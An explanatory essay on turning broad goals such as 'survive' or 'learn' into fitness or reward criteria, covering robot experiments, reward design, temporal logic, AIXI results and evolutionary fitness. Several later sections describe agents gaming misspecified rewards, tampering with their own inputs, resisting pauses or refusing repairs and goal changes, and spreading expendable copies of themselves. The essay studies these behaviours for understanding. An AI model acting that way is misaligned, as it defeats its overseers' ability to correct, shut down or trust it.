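# Can broad goals such as "survive" or "learn" serve as fitness criteria for an optimiser?

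## What does it take to turn a goal into a fitness criterion?

An optimiser searches for candidates that score higher on some criterion. The candidates can be computer programs, neural network settings, engineering designs or living organisms. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers usually choose a narrow criterion, such as games won. Some have asked whether a broad goal such as "survive" or "learn" could replace it.

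*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the word more strictly. A system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger later told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define" and that rival definitions exist. Evolutionary algorithms and learning algorithms qualify under both the looser and the stricter definition.

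An optimiser has to compare its candidates, so it needs a number for each one or, in some methods, a ranking that somebody has to supply. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses the same requirement to distinguish learning from other kinds of change. A robot changes as its parts wear out, but nobody calls that learning, because no measure of performance improves.

### A robot with a battery

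A small wheeled robot, for example, might forage for pellets in a walled arena. Its battery runs down as it drives, and there is a charger in one corner. Its owners would like to tell it to survive, or to learn.

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada used a robot much like this one, but without the pellets. It was 55 mm across and drove around a 40 by 45 cm arena. Its simulated battery lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and recharged instantly whenever the robot crossed a black patch under a lamp. An evolutionary algorithm set the connection strengths of the neural network that steered it. At each step the robot scored V × (1 − i), where V is the average wheel speed and i is the highest proximity-sensor reading, which rises near a wall. The formula has no term for the battery or the charger, but recharging gave the robot more steps in which to score.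 After 240 generations, the best robot drove at nearly full speed and returned to the charger when about a tenth of its charge remained.

Floreano and Mondada made many decisions before they switched the robot on, and other engineers might make different ones.

### Four decisions

Ruth counts the robot as alive while its battery holds any charge. Owen objects that a robot with a full battery and a jammed wheel is useless, so he also requires working motors and sensors. Either way, the score has only two values. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) point out that a single agent without prior knowledge cannot predict a "dead" state that it has never encountered, so only the evolution of many agents could optimise such a score. They regard pain and pleasure as finer-grained substitutes, which mislead whenever staying alive requires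 going through pain. Success at "learn" is even harder to define. Ruth gives a point for each patch of floor the robot has mapped, while Owen gives points for better predictions of the next sensor reading. If the pellets keep moving, a robot with a complete map can still predict badly.

They also disagree about what has to survive. Ruth scores each robot separately. Owen has ten robots sharing one charger and scores the group, so a robot that runs out of power while leaving the charger free can still belong to the winning team. If somebody copies the control program into a new body, Owen may say that the robot survived and Ruth that it died. The same question arises for learning. In Floreano and Mondada's experiment, the network's connections did not change during a robot's life, so no individual acquired any lasting skill, although the population improved from one generation to the next.

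A fitness criterion also needs a period, or horizon, which sets how far ahead a score counts. Floreano and Mondada ended every life at 150 steps, roughly a minute, so a robot that could have run for an hour had no advantage over one that would have failed at step 151. Reinforcement learning usually adds a discount factor, γ, which makes each later step count for less than the one before. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r is the number received at each step. Suppose the robot can have one point now or ten points after a drive of 500 steps. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses γ = 0.99 in its simulations. At that value, the ten distant points are worth 0.07 now, and the robot does better to stay put. With γ = 0.999 they are worth about 6, and it does better to set off. Exploration also uses charge immediately and brings any reward later, so an engineer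 who picks γ for convenience is also deciding how much exploration is worthwhile.

The last decision is how to measure success and trade it off against other things. The battery level on the robot's gauge is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal but can diverge from it. A robot whose faulty gauge always read "full" would get the top score. The criterion must also set how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Floreano and Mondada multiplied speed by clearance from the walls, so a robot with no speed scored nothing. If they had added the two, a robot parked in the middle of the arena would have scored half the maximum. Ruth will accept a scuffed wall in exchange for ten more minutes of running, and Owen will not. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes earlier researchers on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on a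 scuffed wall.

### Scoring a life and training an agent

A fitness function gives each candidate a number, here at the end of its trial, and an evolutionary search keeps or discards the candidate based on that number. The candidate does not need to receive the number. A reward function gives a learning agent a number, the reward, at every step. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, to increase the discounted sum of these rewards.

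Singh and colleagues showed that the best reward function for a given fitness function can differ greatly from it. They simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent was not hungry added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, letting agents learn with each one over lives of 75,000 steps and averaging the resulting fitness across environments. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Results were best with a penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and some reward functions that kept agents drinking enough left them too little time to eat.

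In a second experiment, the food was inside boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function for that version rewarded the agent for opening boxes. Agents trained on it practised opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could eat as soon as food appeared. If fitness had been measured only over the first half, every agent would have scored zero.

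*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. In the water experiment, a reward for eating alone seems to pass that test, yet it trained worse agents. The test assumes that the agent has already found the maximum, but a real learner has one life to look for it. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Sorg, therefore distinguish between reward's role in defining the task and its role in guiding the agent towards it with "bread crumbs".

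Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action and not on history. A version of one of their examples applies to the robot, which passes two feeding sites and can strip each one bare or leave some pellets behind. The owner accepts any routine except stripping both. If the three acceptable routines are to share the top score, stripping either site alone must not change the score. Stripping both then doesn't change it either, so the forbidden routine ties with the others. If the owner lets the acceptable routines differ in score, a small penalty for each stripped site puts the forbidden routine last, but it also creates a ranking among the other three that the owner never intended.

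### The goal an agent ends up with

The resulting agent does not automatically pursue either kind of score as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is *optimised* to do from what, if anything, it *optimises for*. They call the criterion used in the search the base objective. If the search produces an optimiser, they call that optimiser's own objective the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Their example is human beings, whom natural selection shaped for reproduction but who sometimes choose not to have children, though they present this as an analogy that would not hold up under close scrutiny.

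Floreano and Mondada describe homing and recharging as sub-goals that the robot created for itself. The fitness formula, V × (1 − i), has no term for either. They have some evidence for this description, because the robot avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight for it when the battery was low, and the activity of one of the network's five hidden units rose as the charge ran out. On the stricter definition, homing and recharging probably don't count as goals, since nothing Floreano and Mondada report shows the network comparing possible plans. A rule that sets wheel speeds in response to a low battery reading and a bright light could produce the same trips.

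### Wrong scores and tied scores

A criterion is misspecified when it ranks an unwanted behaviour above the wanted one. Suppose Ruth gives the robot a point each time it docks at the charger, because docking is sensible. A robot that rolls on and off the charger all day will then outscore one that forages. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards and found them making this kind of mistake. The experts judged how good each action was in its situation, while the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards. One remedy is to score only the final result, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but Booth and colleagues note that agents struggle to learn from such sparse scores, so designers often replace them. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated criterion in a way that defeats its purpose. DeepMind (2020) attributes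 it to how the task is stated rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

An underspecified criterion gives wanted and unwanted behaviour the same score, so selection between them depends on something else. In an earlier experiment, Floreano and Mondada had used a longer formula that penalised any difference between the speeds of the two wheels. They later dropped this penalty and noticed that, without it, a robot spinning on the spot in open space could score as much per step as one driving across the arena. The battery still put spinning at a disadvantage, because a robot that spun until its charge ran out could collect at most 50 of the 150 possible points.

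Ties can also stay hidden for as long as the training conditions last. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" score the same there, and the difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) takes another example from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in a situation neither ever reaches. No Markov reward can rank one above the other. If Owen's robot never meets a flood, its survival score doesn't depend on what it would do in one.

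### Means and ends

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In the experiments above, survival and learning were only means to a higher score. Floreano and Mondada scored speed and clearance, and recharging gave the robot more time to score. Singh and colleagues scored eating, and practice with empty boxes helped the agents eat. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would share instrumental goals such as staying in operation.

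Making survival the criterion reverses this order. A robot whose goal is to collect pellets has a reason to recharge as long as there are pellets to collect. If its goal is to survive, pellets matter only if they help keep it running, and its best strategy may be to stay on the charger. Potapov and colleagues add that even an agent with well-chosen survival heuristics, such as curiosity, "will still be motivated not to survive, but to maximize the given value function."

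People still want such goals, mostly because of biology. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that nature defines no reward function for organisms and infers that evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences. He looks for rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations in any environment. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) says that in AI an engineer normally supplies the reward, while biologists trace the source of motivation to evolution across generations. Simulations can partly imitate this. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), rewards for eating and moving evolved in a population where agents were born and died, although evolution stopped when food was too plentiful. Gershman grants that natural selection may well have produced all biological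 intelligence, but argues that knowing this does little to reveal the principles behind intelligent behaviour.

A looser criterion also saves labour. Floreano and Mondada found that scoring even a simple task properly takes effort and repeated trials, because nobody can list in advance everything an autonomous robot should do. Their looser criterion didn't require such a list, but it did not carry over easily to a harder arena. With obstacles present from the start, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. When the obstacles were added only after the robots had learned to find the charger, almost 1,000 hours of evolution produced robots that could reach it from very few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada nevertheless suggested removing the fitness function and reproducing the robots that live longest.

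## Can "survive" be written as a formula?

Floreano and Mondada suggest reproducing the robots that live longest, but this still requires a rule for comparing lifetimes. Engineers can give a robot one point for every step it is alive. They can score the probability that it is alive after T steps, or that it never dies. They can also score whether its battery level and temperature stay within a safe range. Each rule is a reasonable interpretation of "survive", but different rules can rank the same two robots in opposite orders.

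### Two policies

Suppose Ruth and Owen have two policies for their robot. Policy A keeps it in a workshop, where it has a 1% risk of death at every step. Policy B sends it across a busy corridor to a quieter room, with a 5% risk on each of the first five steps and 0.1% on every step after that. The probability of surviving T steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one, which is 0.99^T for A and, for T ≥ 5, 0.95^5 × 0.999^(T − 5) for B.

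| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being alive after 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Probability of being alive after 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| One point per step alive, no time limit | 99 | 777 |
| One point per step alive, γ = 0.95 | 16.6 | 15.6 |
| One point per step alive, γ = 0.99 | 49.7 | 71.1 |
| Probability of never dying | 0 | 0 |

A robot is more likely to be alive under policy A up to step 27, and under policy B from step 28 onwards. If Owen tests both policies for 20 steps because longer tests are expensive, he will keep A, and a robot that has to run for 100 steps will be about half as likely to last as it would under B.

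Giving one point per step avoids the choice of T only if trials have no time limit. The expected total is then the expected lifetime, and B's is nearly eight times A's. But real trials end. If Ruth adds up the points over a trial of fixed length, B overtakes A only when the trial lasts at least 56 steps, because the total includes the early steps on which A did better. The ranking also depends on the discount factor, with A scoring higher at γ = 0.95 and B at γ = 0.99.

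Expected lifetime also rewards long shots. One policy might destroy the robot on the first step nine times out of ten and otherwise keep it running for 100,000 steps. Its average lifetime is about 10,000 steps, twice that of a policy certain to last 5,000. An owner with a single robot would probably prefer the second policy.

Using the probability of never dying avoids the need to choose a horizon, but it gives A and B the same score of zero, because any risk that stays above some fixed level, however small, eventually kills the robot. A policy that drives the robot down the stairs on its first step also scores zero. A policy scores above zero only if its risk falls quickly enough for all the future risks to add up to a finite number. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves at every step, the robot has a 98% chance of living for ever. Few real machines have a risk that falls like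 that, so for most purposes "never die" doesn't determine which policy is best, because every available policy ties.

### Staying inside a viability zone

An engineer can also score the robot's internal condition instead of waiting for it to die. Yoshida (2016) ​borrows this approach in *On Reward Function for Survival* from Ashby, who built an early self-stabilising machine, and from researchers on animal behaviour. Each variable that affects survival, such as energy or water, forms one axis of a graph. The viability zone is the region where the animal or robot counts as alive. For Ruth and Owen's robot, this zone might be a battery level above 5% and a motor temperature below 80 °C.

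A robot can be inside the zone and already doomed. If its charge will last 10 more steps and the charger is 20 steps away, every gauge reads within range, and a score based on the gauges stays at its maximum until the charge runs out.

The engineer must also decide whether a brief exit from the zone counts as much as a long one. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can reach its goal by two routes. A shortcut takes it through a bad state for exactly one step, while a ledge usually avoids the bad state but sometimes traps the agent there for ever. If the aim is to reach the goal without ever entering the bad state, the ledge is better whenever it offers any chance of success, because the shortcut always fails.

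Suppose the designer tries to express this aim with one point for the goal, a penalty for each step in the bad state, and a discount factor γ = 0.8. If the ledge has a 10% chance of trapping the agent, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose the ledge. If the chance is 30%, no penalty does. The discounted penalty for being stuck forever is five times the penalty for a single step, so a 30% chance of getting stuck carries an expected penalty of 1.5 steps, compared with one step for the shortcut. Raising the penalty per step increases both in the same proportion. The right reward therefore depends on the probability of slipping, which the designer may not know.

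### The log of the survival probability

Yoshida replaces the sharp boundary of the viability zone with a probability of surviving the next step, which depends on the robot's state. This probability is high in the middle of the zone and low outside it, but never zero. Yoshida then looks for a reward function that makes an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm maximise the probability of surviving all T steps.

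If p₁ is the probability of surviving the first step, p₂ the second, and so on, then the probability of surviving all T steps, for one particular history of states, is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. Reinforcement learning maximises sums, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T. Yoshida therefore makes the reward at each step the log of the probability of surviving the next one. The highest possible reward is zero, for a step without risk. A 99% chance of survival gives −0.01, and a 50% chance gives −0.69.

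But the same policy can produce many histories, because luck affects where the robot ends up. The true probability of survival is the average of the products over all these possible histories. The learning algorithm maximises the average of the logs of these products, which is never greater than the log of their average. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the log of the survival probability, rather than the survival probability itself.

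Yoshida reaches this bound by splitting the log survival probability into the bound and a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence, which is never negative, measures how far the distribution of all histories the policy produces differs from the distribution of histories of surviving runs. If every history carries the same risks, the two distributions match, so the divergence is zero and the log score ranks policies correctly. This is true of A and B, whose risks depend only on the step number.

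When survival depends on luck, the log reward can reverse the ranking of two routes. Suppose one route always gives the robot a 0.5 chance of survival. The other leads to a door that is open half the time. The robot's chance is 0.95 if the door is open and 0.15 if it is shut, which averages to 0.55. If Ruth sends 100 robots each way, she should expect 55 back from the door route and 50 from the other. But the average log score is −0.97 for the door route and −0.69 for the other. An agent trained on this reward will take the route on which fewer robots survive, because the log gives a large penalty to the 0.15 chance.

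Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid with two objects, one food and one poison. At first the agent did not know which was which. Its battery started at 60 out of 100, lost 1 at every step and gained 5 when the agent ate the food. The probability of surviving a step was highest at a battery level of 60 and fell as the level moved away from 60 in either direction. Eating the poison halved that probability, and the agent got no bonus for eating. The agent could see its own position, the positions of the objects, what it had just eaten, and which of 20 bands its battery level fell into.

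An agent that chose its actions at random had a median lifetime of at most 25 steps. The trained agent's median lifetime rose during training. The agent also ate more food, kept its battery near 60, and ate a median of zero poison objects. So the reward works on a small problem. The comparison is only with random behaviour, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether a reward of one point per step would have done as well. Yoshida also grants that another reward might teach survival faster.

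The paper criticises earlier work for using rewards that designers made up by hand. Using the logarithm of the survival probability as the reward removes some of that guesswork, but the designer still has to choose the probability. In the grid, Yoshida set it by hand to exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the battery level. Its logarithm is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 60, much like the rule for a thermostat. The agent therefore has the same chance of surviving a step, about 20%, with a full battery as with one at 20. Yoshida suggests that evolution could supply the survival probability instead.

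The choice of horizon matters here too. The derivation uses an undiscounted average over T steps, but the experiment trained the agent with γ = 0.95. With that discount, the total log score is −0.20 for policy A above and −0.25 for policy B, so the robot would stay in the workshop. With no discount, the average log reward per step over a very long run is −0.010 for A and −0.001 for B, which favours B. This average distinguishes two policies that both score zero under "never die", but it doesn't account for how many robots are lost in the corridor.

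### "Always stay safe"

Engineers who need guarantees often state goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A safety specification requires the system to be in a safe state at every step, for ever, and a policy's score is the probability that it meets this requirement. If "safe" means "alive", this is the "never die" criterion. Reinforcement-learning algorithms need rewards, so engineers usually convert the specification into a reward function and train on that.

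*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that no discounted reward can do this in every environment, even if the reward depends on the whole history. The paper proves this for "eventually reach the goal" and notes that the same proof works for safety with small changes. Discounted rewards fail because their total depends mostly on the early steps, while a violation of "always" can come at any time.

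Suppose one robot takes a single 1% risk of dying and is then safe for ever, while another has a one-in-a-million risk of dying at every step. The first has a 0.99 probability of never dying, and the second is certain to die eventually. Yet with one point per step and γ = 0.99, their expected scores are 99 and 99.99, so the second robot ranks higher. Raising γ above about 0.9999 corrects the order, but a γ just above 0.9999 gets it wrong again if the second robot's risk per step is one in a billion. The designer has to fix the reward before knowing the risks, and for any fixed reward there is an environment in which it fails.

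Averaging avoids this difficulty. The robot gets one point for every safe step until its first failure and none afterwards. Its average reward over infinite time is 1 if it never fails and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability of never failing. Alur and colleagues confirm that this conversion always preserves the best policies. But a robot learning from experience can only estimate its risks, and small errors in that estimate can ruin the result.

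*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. A robot in a safe state can press one of two buttons at each step. One is harmless, the other has a tiny probability δ of causing a permanent failure, and the robot doesn't know which is which. It stays safe for ever if it always presses the harmless button, but is certain to fail eventually if it always presses the other.

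Suppose δ is one in a million. After 1,000 presses of the dangerous button, the robot has about a 0.1% chance of having seen a failure. After a million presses, it still has a 37% chance of having seen none. It would need about three million presses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then a risk of one in a billion would still look like no risk. Zero risk and a very small risk are therefore almost impossible to tell apart in any finite record, even though over infinite time survival is certain with zero risk and death is certain with any fixed risk above zero.

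Alur and colleagues draw two conclusions from this kind of example in their 2021 paper. The first is about robust conversions, which guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the new task is also nearly optimal for the original one. They prove that no robust conversion from safety to discounted reward exists if each step of the new task uses at most a fixed number of steps in the real environment. They leave open whether a conversion without that limit could work, but point out that it might be very slow to run.

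They also conclude that no learning algorithm can be "probably approximately correct" for safety specifications. Such an algorithm would, with high probability, make only a limited number of serious mistakes. Engineers could calculate the limit from the size of the problem and the accuracy they want, without already knowing the probabilities that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Algorithms with this guarantee do exist for discounted rewards.

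The proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and makes at most N mistakes. It uses two environments that differ only in which of two options carries a risk of failure, and the risk is small enough that 2N + 1 steps will pass without a failure at least 90% of the time. In either environment, the algorithm will most likely see no failure in those steps, so it can't tell which environment it is in. No policy is close to optimal in both, so in at least one of them the algorithm will probably make more than N mistakes, which contradicts the assumption.

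Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a goal in this logic is learnable with such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has met it. This condition allows "alive for the next 1,000 steps" but rules out "always alive".

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but a robot may still learn to stay safe in most of the environments it meets. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms for such goals often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning easier.

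### What a deadline changes

With a deadline, tiny risks no longer have enormous consequences. Over 1,000 steps, a robot with no risk survives with probability 1 and a robot with a one-in-a-million risk per step survives with probability 0.999, so mistaking one for the other changes the estimated survival probability by only about 0.001.

Discounting works in much the same way. In the 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues use a discounted version of "always safe" that scores a run at 1 − λᵏ, where k is the number of safe steps before the first failure and λ is a discount factor below 1. They prove that an algorithm can learn this version with the guarantee that the undiscounted one lacks. One discounted point per safe step adds up to (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ), which is the same score multiplied by a constant. So a point per step alive, which looked like the most naive formula, is the learnable form of "always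 stay safe" if the points are discounted.

Littman and colleagues use a random deadline. At each step, the requirement to stay safe has a fixed chance of expiring, and the agent succeeds if it is still safe when the requirement expires. For a robot that must stay alive, this gives the same ranking as the discounted score. With a discount factor of 0.95, the deadline comes after 20 steps on average, and the robot has an 83% chance of surviving until then under policy A and 78% under policy B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the deadline comes after 100 steps on average, and the chances are 50% and 71%.

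A deadline also gives the robot little reason to avoid creating risks that would take effect long afterwards. An owner who wants the robot to last a million steps needs a γ very close to 1, but the closer γ is to 1, the more experience the robot needs to tell small risks apart.

Knowledge of the environment can take the place of a deadline. If Owen knows that any risk in the building is either zero or at least one in 1,000, then 5,000 uneventful presses of a button leave less than a 1% chance that it is dangerous and the robot has been lucky. Alur and colleagues cite algorithms whose guarantees depend on knowing the smallest non-zero probability in the environment, and one that requires knowing which events are possible. A robot exploring somewhere new has neither kind of information.

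### When death counts as zero

Every formula so far also assigns a score to being dead, a score that designers can easily overlook. Martin, Everitt and Hutter study this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates the weights after each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove things about agents in general.

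The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, so a sum of 0.97 means a 3% chance that no observation will ever arrive again. They prove that an agent that maximises reward will treat this kind of death exactly like a state in which it receives zero reward for ever, even though nobody has written that zero into the program.

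Normally, adding the same constant to every reward does not change what an agent does, because every option gains equally. Here the constant is not added to death, which stays at zero. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9. Staying alive is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so the robot avoids death. Now Ruth subtracts 1 from every reward, perhaps to make the robot hurry. Staying alive is then worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the robot's best move is to destroy itself.

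Martin and colleagues prove two results about AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as it has an alternative worth more than zero. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest using the second result for safety, by designing an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, though they admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. They also point out that computable agents might behave differently, but the arithmetic is the same in any program that stops adding up rewards when the agent dies.

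This problem could affect Yoshida's reward, which is never positive. The derivation avoids it by adding up the log-probabilities for all T steps, whether or not the robot is still alive, but in the experiment each episode ended when the agent died. Suppose a robot faces a step that it has only a 1% chance of surviving, which gives a reward of −4.6. If nothing counts after death, eating the poison first raises the expected total to about −3.0. The poison adds a penalty of 0.7, but half the time it kills the robot before the larger penalty applies. A robot trying to survive should leave the poison alone. Yoshida's agent did learn to avoid the poison, so the problem apparently didn't arise on that grid.

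Designers can prevent this by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with all the other rewards. They then have to decide how bad death is compared with a poor life, which the word "survive" leaves open.

### Learning from one's own death

An agent also needs a way to find out what kills it. Potapov and colleagues doubted that a single agent could do this alone, and more experience does not help AIXI do it. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives in a risky environment, the more it believes the environment is safe. In the long run, its estimate of the risk on the path it is taking falls to zero, whatever the true risk.

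Suppose a robot starts out thinking it equally likely that its workshop is safe and that the workshop carries a 1% risk of death per step. After surviving 100 steps, it should put the probability of the risky workshop at 27%, and after 500 steps at less than 1%. This reasoning is sound, since survival is evidence of safety. But the only observation that could strongly support the risky hypothesis is the robot's own death, after which it can't update its estimate. Someone watching 1,000 robots in the risky workshop would see more than 600 of them die within 100 steps and could easily estimate the risk.

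The agent can keep believing that an action is deadly if it never tries that action. Martin and colleagues describe an AIXI that stands near a cliff and always chooses not to jump, so its experience gives it no reason to revise its belief that jumping would kill it. Only an agent that takes risks and survives them becomes convinced that it can't die.

A solitary agent therefore has to learn about death from elsewhere. Yoshida assumes that the survival probability is available to the robot's body or learning program from the start, so the robot gets a bad reward for a low battery long before it would die. Potapov and colleagues ask whether an agent could discover useful habits such as curiosity for itself, and answer that it would at least have to stay alive until it had learned them.

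### Whose survival?

Each training episode for Yoshida's agent ended when the agent died, and the next began with the values it had learned so far. The agent died thousands of times according to the signal that marked it as alive or dead, but it never died if survival means keeping the table of learned values. An animal usually loses what it has learned when it dies, but a program can be stopped, changed or duplicated, and a formula for survival has to specify whether the program has survived in each case.

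Pausing is the simplest case. Martin and colleagues define an agent as dead only if it never receives another observation, so a robot that Ruth switches off on Friday and on again on Monday has not died. If its score counts the robot's own steps, the pause doesn't lower the score, but if it counts clock hours, the robot loses a weekend's worth of points. The robot has a reason to resist the pause itself only in the second case, although in either case it might resist because of the risk that nobody will switch it back on.

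Editing is harder, because some changes seem to preserve an agent and others to replace it. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers an agent modelled on AIXI whose code is part of its environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agent can also alter its own inputs. They compare agents that seek reward, goals, accurate predictions and knowledge. For them, survival means preserving the integrity of the code, and a main result is that, "under reasonable circumstances", the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

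Nobody told the agent in this result to survive. The likely explanation is that an agent that controls its inputs can give itself the maximum reward at every step, and can then lose reward only if something changes the code that does this. The result does not show that every reward-seeking agent would act this way, because it assumes that the agent can tamper with its own inputs. In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment can read the agent's description but not change it, so only the agent can change it.

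If survival means keeping the code intact, then every edit counts as death, even a repair that would have kept the robot running for another year. A robot scored this way should refuse the repair. The definition may also protect too little. Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that an agent's memory is part of its environment too, so the environment can alter it. A robot whose memory had been erased but whose code was untouched would count as surviving, though someone who knew the robot might say it was gone.

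"Survive" could also apply to the agent's goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to rewrite itself is harmless in an agent only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the resulting future by its current goal. A pellet-collecting robot of this kind would accept faster code but not a new goal, because a robot with a new goal would collect fewer pellets. If its current goal were to keep running, it should accept almost any edit that would make it run for longer, even a change to that goal.

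Copying changes the numbers most. Suppose Owen installs the control program in ten robots that all follow policy A, and that their risks are independent. Each robot has a 37% chance of being alive after 100 steps, but the chance that at least one is alive is 99%, compared with 70% for a single robot following the safer policy B. If the criterion is that some copy of the program survives, making copies is a better strategy than being careful, and the program can treat each robot as expendable. If the criterion is the number of copies alive, the score grows with every robot the program can get into, and the criterion begins to resemble reproductive fitness more than survival.

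## Does natural selection use survival as a fitness criterion?

People who propose "survive" as a criterion often argue that natural selection optimised organisms for survival and produced human intelligence, so an engineer who optimises programs for survival might get something similar. This argument assumes that natural selection has a criterion and that the criterion is survival.

Floreano and Mondada's algorithm scored each candidate before deciding which ones to copy, but natural selection has no scoring step. Some organisms die young and others leave many offspring. If this difference is partly inherited, the traits of the more prolific organisms become more common. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, the fitness function in nature emerges from survival and reproduction rather than being defined by anyone. Biologists calculate fitness to explain or predict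 which traits will spread, but these calculations don't affect which organisms survive or reproduce.

Natural selection favours survival only when it leads to reproduction. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and soon dies. A mutant salmon that skipped spawning and lived for another ten years would leave no descendants to inherit its longevity.

### What biologists mean by fitness

Many biologists define an organism's fitness as its expected number of offspring, meaning the average number that organisms of its type would leave in the same environment. The simplest definition is the number of offspring it actually leaves, but this has two problems. If lightning killed one of two identical twins before it could breed, its fitness would be zero, even though it was no worse than its sibling. The claim that the fittest organisms leave the most offspring would also be true by definition and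 explain nothing.

Even the type with the higher value of this average can be outcompeted. Suppose one type of insect leaves 2 offspring per parent every year, while another leaves 4 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. Parents die after breeding, and good and bad years alternate, starting with a good one.

| Year | Steady type | Alternating type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
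| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 |

The alternating type has the higher average, 2.25 offspring a year against 2. But populations grow by multiplication, so its long-run growth rate is the geometric mean, √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.41 a year. After ten years, the steady type is 32 times as numerous. A biologist who counted after one year would have judged the alternating type fitter, and one who counted after three years would have found a tie.

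If good and bad years instead come at random with equal chances, expected numbers are even more misleading. The fluctuating type's expected population after ten years is about 3,300, more than three times that of the steady type, yet it is behind 83% of the time. A few cases with unusually many good years produce the high average, and the chance that the fluctuating type is ahead shrinks towards zero over time.

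The variable type loses to the steady type because a bad year hits all its members at once. If each insect's luck were independent, about half of a large population would do well in any given year. The variable type would then grow by a factor of about 2.25 every year and overtake the steady type. A single insect's expected number of offspring is the same whether luck is shared or independent, so that number can't be used alone to predict which type will spread.

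Counting only an organism's own offspring also leaves out what it does for its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Inclusive fitness adds these effects, weighted by how closely each relative is related to the organism. Full siblings share half their genes by descent and first cousins an eighth. If a bird gives up one chick of its own to help its sister raise three more, those three count as 1.5 of its own, so the genes behind the helping tend to spread. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight first cousins, the numbers at which the copies of his genes saved would, on average, equal the copies lost.

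Selection also depends on how a type compares with its competitors, so it can favour a type that is dying out. Suppose two types start with 1,000 members each and leave 0.9 and 0.6 offspring per member in every generation. Both shrink, but after five generations the first has risen from 50% to 88% of the population, even though it has only 590 members left.

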